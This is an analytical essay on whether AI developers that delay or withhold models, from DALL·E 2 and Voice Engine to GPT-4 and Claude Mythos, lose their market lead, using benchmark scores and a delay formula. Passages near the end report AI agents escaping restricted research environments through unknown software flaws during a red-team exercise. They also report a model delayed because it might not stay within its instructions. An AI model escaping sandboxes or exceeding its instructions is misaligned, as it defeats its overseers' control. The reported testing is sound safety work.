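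Google's researchers published their reasons before anyone knew which companies would lead the market. They worried about misuse, and they had trained Imagen partly on a collection of web images known to contain pornography and racist slurs. In small internal tests, the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match jobs to gender stereotypes. *“Parti” Time* quotes a passage in which Google also named deepfakes as a risk of Parti. Image quality may also have been a reason, since Imagen's pictures were less convincing when they showed people.

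*Google releases text-to-image AI model Imagen for public use* (2022) describes how Google let the public try Imagen in AI Test Kitchen in November 2022, but only in two narrow demonstrations. One let users design an imaginary city. Most people could not use a Google image generator freely until February 2024, when Google added one to Bard.

Two start-ups did not wait to release their image generators to the public. Midjourney opened its generator to everyone on 12 July 2022. The Decoder judged it less detailed and less realistic than DALL·E 2, but good at artistic pictures. On 22 August, Stability AI and its research partners released Stable Diffusion. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home. VentureBeat noted that, unlike DALL·E and Midjourney,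 it had no limits on violent, pornographic or racist pictures.

The best available counts come mostly from the companies or from press reports:

| Date | System | Use |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Midjourney | several hundred thousand customers, millions of images a day |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion (testers only) | over 10,000 testers, 1.7 million images a day |
| 28 Sep 2022 | DALL·E 2 | over 1.5 million users, over 2 million images a day |
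| 3 Nov 2022 | DALL·E 2 | over 3 million users, over 4 million images a day |
| August 2023 | Stable Diffusion | over 10 million users |
| 2023 | Midjourney | 14.8 million members on the chat service Discord, $200 million of revenue |
| August 2025 | Midjourney | over 20 million users, after reported revenue of $300 million in 2024 |

Counts of users and counts of images give different impressions. Stable Diffusion's testers made up to 170 images each per day, while DALL·E's users averaged just over one a day. DALL·E charged for requests beyond a small free allowance, which gave users a reason to make fewer images.

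The waiting list kept people out. The number of DALL·E users doubled in the 36 days after OpenAI removed it, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), although interest in AI pictures was rising everywhere at the time. On the day the list ended, a commenter quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) wrote that DALL·E had "missed the boat". That was premature, but Midjourney pulled ahead over the following year. OpenAI released no successor to DALL·E 2 until October 2023, by which time Midjourney had reached version 5.2. This gap between models probably hurt OpenAI more than opening to the public 78 days after Midjourney.

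The delay also had causes other than caution. A waiting list rations computing power, and The Decoder reported that Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said "there aren't enough computers" for everyone to use such systems. Competition may also have shortened the wait. OpenAI invited its million users eight days after Midjourney opened and dropped the waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. The invitations were probably already planned, however, because eight days is too short to prepare a paid service.

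OpenAI and Google both won back image users in 2025. OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in roughly the first week. Midjourney, by comparison, had attracted about 20 million users in three years. Google released its Nano Banana image generator in August, which probably explains much of Gemini's growth that year. Midjourney remained a good business, but it could not reach as many people as a chatbot that hundreds of millions already used.

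The faster releases did some harm. In March 2023 Midjourney users spread fake pictures of police tackling Donald Trump. Midjourney could tighten its rules because it ran its model on its own servers, but Stability AI could not recall Stable Diffusion from people who had already downloaded it. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material from the internet, said it had found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images on one forum. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make such images offline. Google's restraint could not have prevented much of this harm, because Stable Diffusion came out 91 days after Google announced Imagen.

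Disney and Universal sued Midjourney for copyright infringement in June 2025 (TIME, 2025). But a slower release would not have settled whether Midjourney could lawfully make pictures of the studios' characters.

### Voices

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned from recordings and their transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would make for a given text. To copy a new voice, it starts with random noise and removes it in steps until the result matches how the person in the sample would say the words. It needs no extra training on that person, so a short video posted online is enough to copy their voice.

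OpenAI withheld Voice Engine's ability to copy voices but sold its other speech features. The model produced ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023, and from November developers could buy access to six preset voices based on professional actors. OpenAI had also planned a pilot programme to let developers sign up for voice cloning, but scaled it back on ethical grounds, according to Edwards (2024), *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won’t Release the Tech Yet*.

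Instead, on 29 March 2024, OpenAI described the model publicly and limited cloning to a few partners, who had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI gave the risk of impersonation in an election year as a reason, and urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. That warning could be useful even if other companies sold voice cloning.

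Meta had made a similar choice nine months earlier. On 16 June 2023 it announced Voicebox, a model that could generate speech in six languages and edit recordings, but withheld the model and code because of "the potential risks of misuse". The Independent noted that Meta did not name specific harms. Microsoft kept its voice model, VALL-E, private for the same reason, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

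OpenAI has relaxed its restriction only slightly. In December 2025 it announced broader access to custom voices, but only for eligible customers (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). In October 2026 its instructions to developers still required customers to apply to its sales team and supply a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. By then any developer could create a new voice from a written description, though OpenAI told them not to request an imitation of a named person.

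ElevenLabs, a start-up founded in 2022, launched voice cloning in early 2023. Its growth since then gives some idea of the market that OpenAI and Meta left open. One measure of that growth is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions and contracts.

| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | $9 million |
| January 2024 | – | $1.1 billion |
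| October 2024 | about $90 million | – |
| January 2025 | – | $3.3 billion |
| September 2025 | over $200 million | $6.6 billion |
| December 2025 | $350 million | – |
| February 2026 | – | $11 billion |
| April 2026 | over $500 million | – |
| September 2026 | – | $22 billion |

The October 2024 revenue figure is an outside estimate from Asplund, in *ElevenLabs at $90M ARR*. The later figures come from the company, including those for December 2025 and April 2026, which Chowdhry (2026) reports in *ElevenLabs*.

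OpenAI's refusal to sell cloning explains only part of this growth. ElevenLabs (2026) attributes much of it to conversational agents, which handle tasks such as refunds and insurance renewals for businesses. These agents don't need to copy a particular person's voice, so businesses could use the preset voices OpenAI sells. But OpenAI could have competed strongly in cloning. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* cites an estimated price of about $1 an hour for Voice Engine. ElevenLabs charged $11 for 100,000 characters, or roughly $6 an hour at a normal speaking speed.

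Even so, OpenAI gave up little relative to its size. At the end of 2025, ElevenLabs' recurring revenue was less than 2% of OpenAI's run rate of more than $20 billion, so taking every ElevenLabs customer would hardly have changed OpenAI's finances. The small loss may explain why the restriction lasted so long, and it makes Voice Engine weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if caution threatened its main product.

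Soon after ElevenLabs launched its service, users of the message board 4chan used it to make celebrities appear to read hateful texts, and the company limited cloning to paying customers. In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's primary election, thousands of voters in the state received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice (Fortune, 2024). Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, concluded that the caller had very probably used ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Investors valued ElevenLabs at $1.1 billion that same month, so the misuse did not stop its growth.

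OpenAI could not keep voice cloning away from impostors, because several start-ups already sold it. But a cheaper tool from a company with far more customers would probably have attracted more impostors, so OpenAI's restraint may still have prevented some fraud, though nobody can measure how much.

### Video

OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024 and gave access to safety testers and a few artists and film-makers. Paying ChatGPT users got access on 9 December, 298 days later.

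Competitors announced or launched their own video generators in the meantime. Google announced Veo in May, with a waiting list of its own. In June the Chinese company Kuaishou launched Kling, and the American start-up Luma launched Dream Machine. Runway, another American start-up, had offered a video generator since 2023 and announced a much better one, Gen-3 Alpha, the same month.

Safety was only one of OpenAI's reasons for waiting ten months to release Sora. In October 2024 its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said the company still had to improve the model, deal with impersonation and other safety problems, and find enough computing power. These tasks overlapped, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of the delay each one caused, but computing power seems to have been the main obstacle. OpenAI described the version it released, Sora Turbo, as significantly faster than the one it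 had shown in February, but so many people tried to join that it still had to suspend new registrations on the first day.

The safety measures at launch also suggest that the risk of impersonation did not cause most of the delay. OpenAI had not solved that problem by December, so it let only a few users upload pictures of real people, a limit it could have imposed months earlier. Filters and labels for generated videos also took work, but OpenAI would have had to delay the release anyway because it could not afford to run the model for millions of people.

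No single rival dominated the market. Kuaishou said Kling's revenue was running at more than $100 million a year by March 2025, ten months after its launch. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generated sound along with video.

A second version of Sora came out in autumn 2025 with a social app for sharing short videos, which went viral and alarmed Hollywood, according to AP (2026). In December Disney agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse to OpenAI and take a $1 billion stake in it. But on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, and the two companies wound down their deal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

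Cost was again a large part of the explanation. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reported that Sora had apparently used a massive amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources said it lagged behind competing generators. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* cited an internal memo saying OpenAI needed the computing power for its core priorities. The Decoder also pointed to the app's falling download rank, better and cheaper Chinese video models, and copyright disputes. An earlier launch in 2024 would have fixed none of these problems and might have increased the computing bill.

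It is hard to identify a specific harm from the rivals' head start. The greatest alarm over deepfakes followed OpenAI's own app in 2025, more than a year after Kling and Dream Machine appeared.

### The three markets compared

| System withheld | Length of delay | Who took the market | Did the developer recover it? | Harm from faster releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 175 days until open access | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion | Yes, in 2025, through ChatGPT | Fake news pictures; illegal images made with open models |
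| Imagen and Parti | About 20 months from Imagen's announcement to a widely available Google generator | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion | Yes, in 2025, through Gemini | As for DALL·E 2 |
| Voice Engine | Nearly four years since OpenAI built it, with cloning still restricted | ElevenLabs | No | Fake celebrity recordings; the Biden calls |
| Voicebox | No public release | ElevenLabs | No | As for Voice Engine |
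| Sora | 298 days, probably more for computing power and quality than for safety | Kling, Runway, Luma and Veo shared it | Briefly, in autumn 2025; OpenAI discontinued it in 2026 | No clear case |

Pichai's view that a strong follower can catch up fits the image market well. Voice cloning doesn't test this view because OpenAI and Meta never fully tried to enter that market. OpenAI entered the video market and had a popular app, but gave up because the product cost too much to run.

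### Small models and general-purpose ones

These generators were cheap enough for small companies to build. Midjourney had about ten employees when it opened to the public, and it became profitable within a year without outside investors. OpenAI described Voice Engine as "a small model". When a developer withholds such a system, a start-up can therefore release a similar one within weeks. Frontier language models cost far more, and fewer companies can build them. Amodei estimated that training Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million. A leader that withholds its best general-purpose model may have longer before a rival replaces it, and may prevent more harm in that time.

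But falling behind could also do more harm to developers of general-purpose models. Midjourney could pay for better image models out of its own sales, while developers of general-purpose models have needed billions of dollars from investors or from other businesses. A start-up that loses early customers may struggle to pay for its next model. OpenAI did not take that risk when it withheld voice cloning, because revenue from ChatGPT funded its research.

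Google's work on Imagen suggests why the largest developers could return to the image market. Imagen passes the user's words through a language model, which converts them into numbers that guide the image generator. Google Research found that enlarging the language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the image generator did. Companies that already had the best language models therefore had a technical advantage, in addition to their enormous audience.

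That recovery is weak evidence that a developer could also recover after its general-purpose model falls behind. OpenAI and Google could bring people back to their image generators through ChatGPT and Gemini, but a developer that lost its chatbot users would need another popular product to reach them, as Google had with search.

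## How long a delay a leading developer could afford

A developer that delays releasing a model should lose its capability lead only if the delay is longer than the lead. If its rivals need a year to match its best model, for example, it can hold the model back for six months and still release the most capable one. But nobody knows how long a lead will last until it has ended. GPT-4 is the best early test, because OpenAI held it back for months and no other company passed it for almost a year after its release.

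### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. GPT-4's system card, a published report on the model's risks and how they were tested, describes how OpenAI used the time. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to get harmful answers from early versions. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse the kinds of requests that had worked. During this training, OpenAI used a copy of GPT-4 to check replies against written rules, to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. By OpenAI's own measure, the finished model answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Testers of some later OpenAI models had much less time.

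OpenAI could comfortably wait to release GPT-4 because ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, was attracting millions of users in the meantime. Some people were also using GPT-4 without knowing it, for up to five weeks before its release, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on the model, as Microsoft revealed on launch day.

OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 would speed up the race between developers, so it asked forecasters how the timing of the release, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect that race. They predicted that waiting a further six months would slow the race, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI released the model in March. It called the forecasting method experimental and did not publish how large an effect the forecasters expected, so the forecast indicates only the direction of the effect.

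The forecasters were considering the whole industry, but the dates of later releases suggest that OpenAI itself could have waited another six months and probably kept first place, though it would have lost some revenue. No model passed GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) until Claude 3 Opus, 352 days after GPT-4's release. If OpenAI had waited until mid-September 2023 and its rivals had kept to the same dates, GPT-4 would still have been the best public model for more than five months after its release. The rivals might even have been slower without GPT-4 to show them and their investors what was possible.

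OpenAI could not have known this in 2022, when it reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT because it feared a rival's chatbot. It seems to have overestimated its rivals, and a leader that does so will release sooner than it needs to.

### How quickly first place changed hands

In Epoch's September 2026 table, the ECI record changed hands 17 times between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, and the median holder kept it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held the record for a long time, but the three models that followed it held it for only 40, 34 and 38 days. Tenures then grew longer for a while, and o1 held the record for 104 days, but the last three models to lose it had held it for 28, 49 and 47 days.

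Seven weeks understates how long companies stayed ahead, because only nine of the 17 changes put a different company in first place. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. The table below shows the margin by which each new leader beat the previous record. It converts that margin into weeks using Epoch's more recent estimate that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year.

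| Date | New leader | Margin in ECI points | Margin in weeks of progress | Weeks the company stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Feb 2024 | Anthropic | 0.3 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | OpenAI | 1.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Anthropic | 1.2 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | OpenAI | 6.6 | 25 | 29 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Google | 1.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | 2.5 | 9 | 31 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | 2.8 | 10 | 3 |
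| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | 2.0 | 7 | 26 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | 0.8 | 3 | still first in this edition |

The median company stayed first for about 11 weeks. OpenAI stayed first for long spells because it kept releasing new models. It set four records in a row between April and October 2025. If it had released nothing after the first, Gemini 3 Pro would have overtaken it in November at the latest. Another rival might have overtaken it earlier with a model missing from Epoch's table, which lists only models that set records.

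### What a delay costs in points

The proposition can be written as a short formula:

$$\text{longest affordable delay} = \frac{\text{lead in points}}{\text{points a rival gains per year}}$$

A rival gaining 14 points a year gains about 1.6 points during a six-week delay and 7 points during a six-month delay. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 Pro by 2.8 points. At that rate, Google could have held it back for about ten weeks before losing its lead. A six-week delay would have left it 1.2 points ahead, but a six-month delay would have left it more than 4 points behind.

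In fact Google had only 23 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 with a score 4.8 points above GPT-5 Pro's, so Gemini 3 Pro would never have held the record if Google had released it six weeks later. The formula was wrong because it assumes that rivals improve a little every day, but their public scores rise only when they release a new model. A lead equal to ten weeks of average progress may therefore last only three weeks if a rival's next release is close.

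The formula also assumes that the developer doesn't change its own model while waiting, that rivals release what they have and don't change pace in response to the delay, and that the scores are exact. But Epoch's 90% intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro overlap, so Google's real lead could have been close to zero.

Even with these faults, the arithmetic is good enough to distinguish short delays from long ones. None of the nine margins in the table reached 7 points, so no company that took first place after GPT-4 had a lead of six months. Five of the nine margins were equivalent to more than six weeks. OpenAI's largest margin, in September 2024, came from the first reasoning models, which used a new method that rivals then had to learn. A developer with a new method can delay longer without losing its lead than one that has only slightly improved on its rivals' products.

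### OpenAI's open-weight model

A delay matters little to a developer that has no lead to lose, as OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025 shows. The company had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In March 2025 Altman announced that it would do so again within months. In June he delayed the release until later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them.

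Chinese developers released strong open-weight models in the meantime. Moonshot AI published the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's second postponement. Alibaba released new versions of its Qwen3 models later in July, and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July.

OpenAI released its two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after the safety postponement. To estimate the most harm someone could do with the larger model, OpenAI's researchers trained a version of it to be good at biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version did not reach the level OpenAI's safety framework classes as high risk.

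Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b as the best American open-weight model, slightly behind the best from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba's model had come out during the delay, but DeepSeek's had been out since May, so OpenAI would not have ranked first among open-weight models even if it had released on time in July. OpenAI also had little to lose commercially, since it earned its money from closed models and launched GPT-5 two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b.

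### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more to lose in 2026, when it held back a model it believed was well ahead. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to a small group of partners working on defence against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made none generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

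The ECI allows a rough check of that estimate. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, scored 162.5. The best public model in early February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2. If Anthropic's February model was already as good as Fable 5, it was 6.3 points ahead, which is 23 weeks of progress at the usual pace and more than enough to cover a four-month delay. But OpenAI gained 5.5 points in the next 11 weeks, nearly twice the usual pace. Its GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, almost closed the gap, and Anthropic took the record in June by 0.8 points.

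On these assumptions, Anthropic used up nearly all of its lead and still came out first, but by a margin too small to be sure of. Its February model was probably weaker than Fable 5, which had four more months of work. If so, its initial lead was smaller. Either way, a rival roughly matched it in general capability within about two months of Anthropic first having such a model, and within weeks of the announcement.

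Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted longer, at least over Chinese developers. Constantin reported that in October Anthropic said China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had a model of this class. The partners had about two of those months, from April to June, to repair their systems before Anthropic released such a model more widely.

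The delay did not visibly hurt sales. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue between April and June, although its best model was not on general sale for most of that quarter. It might have earned more by releasing the model in February, but customers evidently found its other models worth paying for.

Some of this restraint may not have been entirely voluntary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that the decisions Amodei listed in October, including the Mythos delay, came at a substantial cost to the company. But he also thinks that other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced several of those decisions.

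### Why pausing development is different

While Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the public, its own researchers could use them. A company that withholds a good model can still use it to develop the next one, and Anthropic claims in its prospectus that the gains compound because each better model speeds up work on its successor. Zvi reads "closing the loop" in this way as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Anthropic was addressing investors, so it had reason to present its research spending as likely to pay off.

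METR's review of the company gives the claim some outside support. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The public record shows no such doubling yet. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year, the same rate as before. But the two findings can both be correct, because METR's estimate covers only one company and later months.

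Suppose that AI help doubles a developer's pace from 14 points a year to 28, while its rival stays at 14. If the developer withholds a finished model for four months but uses it internally, the rival gains 4.7 points and the developer privately gains 9.3. Its real lead grows by 4.6 points, although the public sees no progress. If the developer instead stops all work for six weeks, it loses 3.2 points of its own progress, twice what it would have lost at the old pace.

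Suppose two developers are on the same accelerating path, and one stops for six weeks and then continues exactly as before. It stays six weeks behind, but the gap in points grows as progress speeds up. The other developer's better models may also attract customers and staff who widen the gap further.

The developers of GPT-4 and Mythos could withstand the delays to those models, but the delays are poor guides to how far a pause in development would set a company back. OpenAI continued its research throughout GPT-4's seven months of testing. Halting research for seven months would have set it back much further, and might well have let a rival build a model as capable as GPT-4's successor first.

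### OpenAI's 11-day pause

OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after a security failure and moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused again in September after another incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. Because the pause covered internal use, OpenAI could not use its best models to develop their successors during those days, as a company that only delays a release can.

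During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape from restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause also benefited others.

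During the same pause, on 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent than earlier ones in completing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied that it would stay within its instructions. The company's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

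According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said that it had paused at a competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, but it did not quantify the disadvantage. Eleven days of progress at 14 points a year come to 0.4 points. Even at double that pace, the loss would be below 1 point, which is less than the ECI can reliably detect. Postponing GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more, because it left the company without the new model it had planned to sell that autumn.

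In late October Zvi thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model on the market, at least until OpenAI's next releases. But Anthropic had released it on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began, so OpenAI would have faced that competition anyway. No one outside OpenAI can yet tell whether the pause delayed any of its later models.

OpenAI complained that it was acting without knowledge of its rivals, and that problem affects the formula too. The formula depends on a developer's lead over its rivals' unreleased models, but the developer can compare its model only with public ones. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a common metric based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and published its own models' progress on it. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that laboratories can hardly compare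 their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures. For now, a developer has to guess how long it can pause without falling behind.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a longer pause, which no incident had prompted. Anthropic had put off the first and largest stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

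By his own figures, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress amounts to 1.6 points, or 3.2 at twice that pace. Anthropic was in a good position to accept a six-week delay, since Globaia's copy of Epoch's data showed Claude Fable 5.2 holding the ECI record that month. The delay also fits the policy Anthropic adopted in February, which ties such restraint to a significant lead.

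Business Today reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it moved well over 100 people from building models to security, alignment and monitoring. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computers to make its most sensitive model weights harder to steal. If the smaller experiments produce ideas for the next model, Anthropic may fall behind by less than six weeks. If the researchers stay in their new jobs after January, the effect on model development will last longer than the delay.

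Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Scripps News reports that Amodei described the setbacks to internal and commercial launches as "costly delays". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote more generally that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He did not give a sum for either claim.

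Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones, though safety work is exempt. Such a rule sets research back much less than a two-week stop would, because researchers can keep using the previous model. For example, if a new model made research 20% faster, a developer that went without it for 14 days would lose about three days' work at the old pace. Under the mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose, the developer would lose 12 to 18 days' work.

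One reason to delay is that errors may compound along with progress. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a model could pass on its flaws to models it helps build, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate". The company also warned that new models might arrive too fast for it to test them properly.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the whole announcement, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also released its products on time, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because its prospectus of 26 October told investors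 of a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The blogger concluded that investors did not think a six-week delay would hurt the company, but noted that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret. Investors may also have liked the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals.

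Google did not slow its releases. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic was therefore using up its lead while a strong rival was moving quickly. The releases are not evidence that Google took advantage of Anthropic's delay, because Google must have trained the models before it could have responded.

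Eli Lifland, who studies the future of AI at the AI Futures Project, argues that a pause of this length is far too short. He thinks making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, therefore wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it. If he is right that safety requires many years of delay, no developer has ever had a long enough lead, and even GPT-4's would have covered only a small part of that time.

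At the start of December 2026, the effect of Anthropic's delay was still unknown. Amodei had said the company would extend the delay if progress on safety was not good enough by January. Anthropic would need time after the delay to train and test the model, so any loss of first place might not appear until well into 2027.

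## Whether less cautious developers did better

Accounts of how caution hurt Google and Anthropic usually compare them with OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT and prospered. But other companies offered the public chatbots earlier in 2022. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August, Character.AI opened its site in September, and Meta put Galactica online two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. If caution makes developers lose the lead, less cautious companies should have gained it, but most of them didn't.

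Whole companies are hard to classify as cautious or careless, though particular releases are easier to judge. Meta gave away its language models but withheld its voice model, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in a hurry but spent months testing GPT-4.

### Bing and Galactica

Microsoft presented its new Bing on 7 February 2023 and told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year. More than a million people joined the waiting list within two days. The chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, soon began insulting users. In one long conversation it told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

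The bad publicity did not drive people away. Bing passed 100 million daily users in March, and about a third of the people trying the chatbot each day were new to Bing. But StatCounter, which estimates shares from visits to websites, shows Bing's share of the world's searches rising only from about 3% before the launch to 3.4% at the end of 2023 and about 4% in 2025. StatCounter does not count people who read an answer in the chat without clicking a link, so it may understate the gain. By Microsoft's rule of thumb, a gain of one point is worth about $2 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the company's revenue. Google still had about nine-tenths of the market in 2025.

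Meta's Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts, lasted three days. Meta had advertised it as a tool that could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users quickly got it to produce confident nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space, and scientists complained that it invented references. ChatGPT, released two weeks later, made the same kind of mistake but became hugely popular. Galactica's errors probably hurt it more because Meta had offered it for scientific work. Meta did not launch a general assistant until September 2023, six months after Google opened Bard, so releasing Galactica early did not lead to an early product that lasted.

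### Stability AI and Character.AI

Stability AI gave away its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which made the model popular but hard to sell. Investors valued the company at about $1 billion in October 2022. Forbes reported in March 2024 that Stability had expected $11 million of revenue in 2023 against about $153 million of costs. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned that month, and new investors rescued the company in June with $80 million. Midjourney released its generator just as quickly but charged a subscription, and it made a profit. The two companies differed more in how they charged for their models than in how cautious they were.

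At Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas offered the public the kind of chatbot that Google had refused to release. Users invented characters and talked with them, often for hours. Investors valued the start-up at $1 billion in March 2023, and its site attracted about 20 million people a month. But subscriptions brought in far too little to pay for frontier models. The founders returned to Google in August 2024 in a deal that valued the company at about $2.5 billion, and Character.AI then largely stopped building its own large models. The founders and investors did well from the early release, but the company did not become a frontier developer.

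Two months after that deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the site's chatbots. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families who had also sued. The lawsuits came after the deal, so they can't be the reason Character.AI gave up its independence. But because of them, Google had to defend itself in court over a kind of product it had once considered too risky to launch.

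### Meta, DeepSeek and xAI

Meta, DeepSeek and xAI built models close to the frontier. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition of the ECI. The last column shows how far each model was from the best public score on the day it came out.

| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | Points behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2-70B | Jul 2023 | 113.6 | 12.6 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 |
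| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | Aug 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 133.1 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 149.2 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Aug 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
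| xAI | Grok-2 | Dec 2024 | 130.8 | 5.9 |
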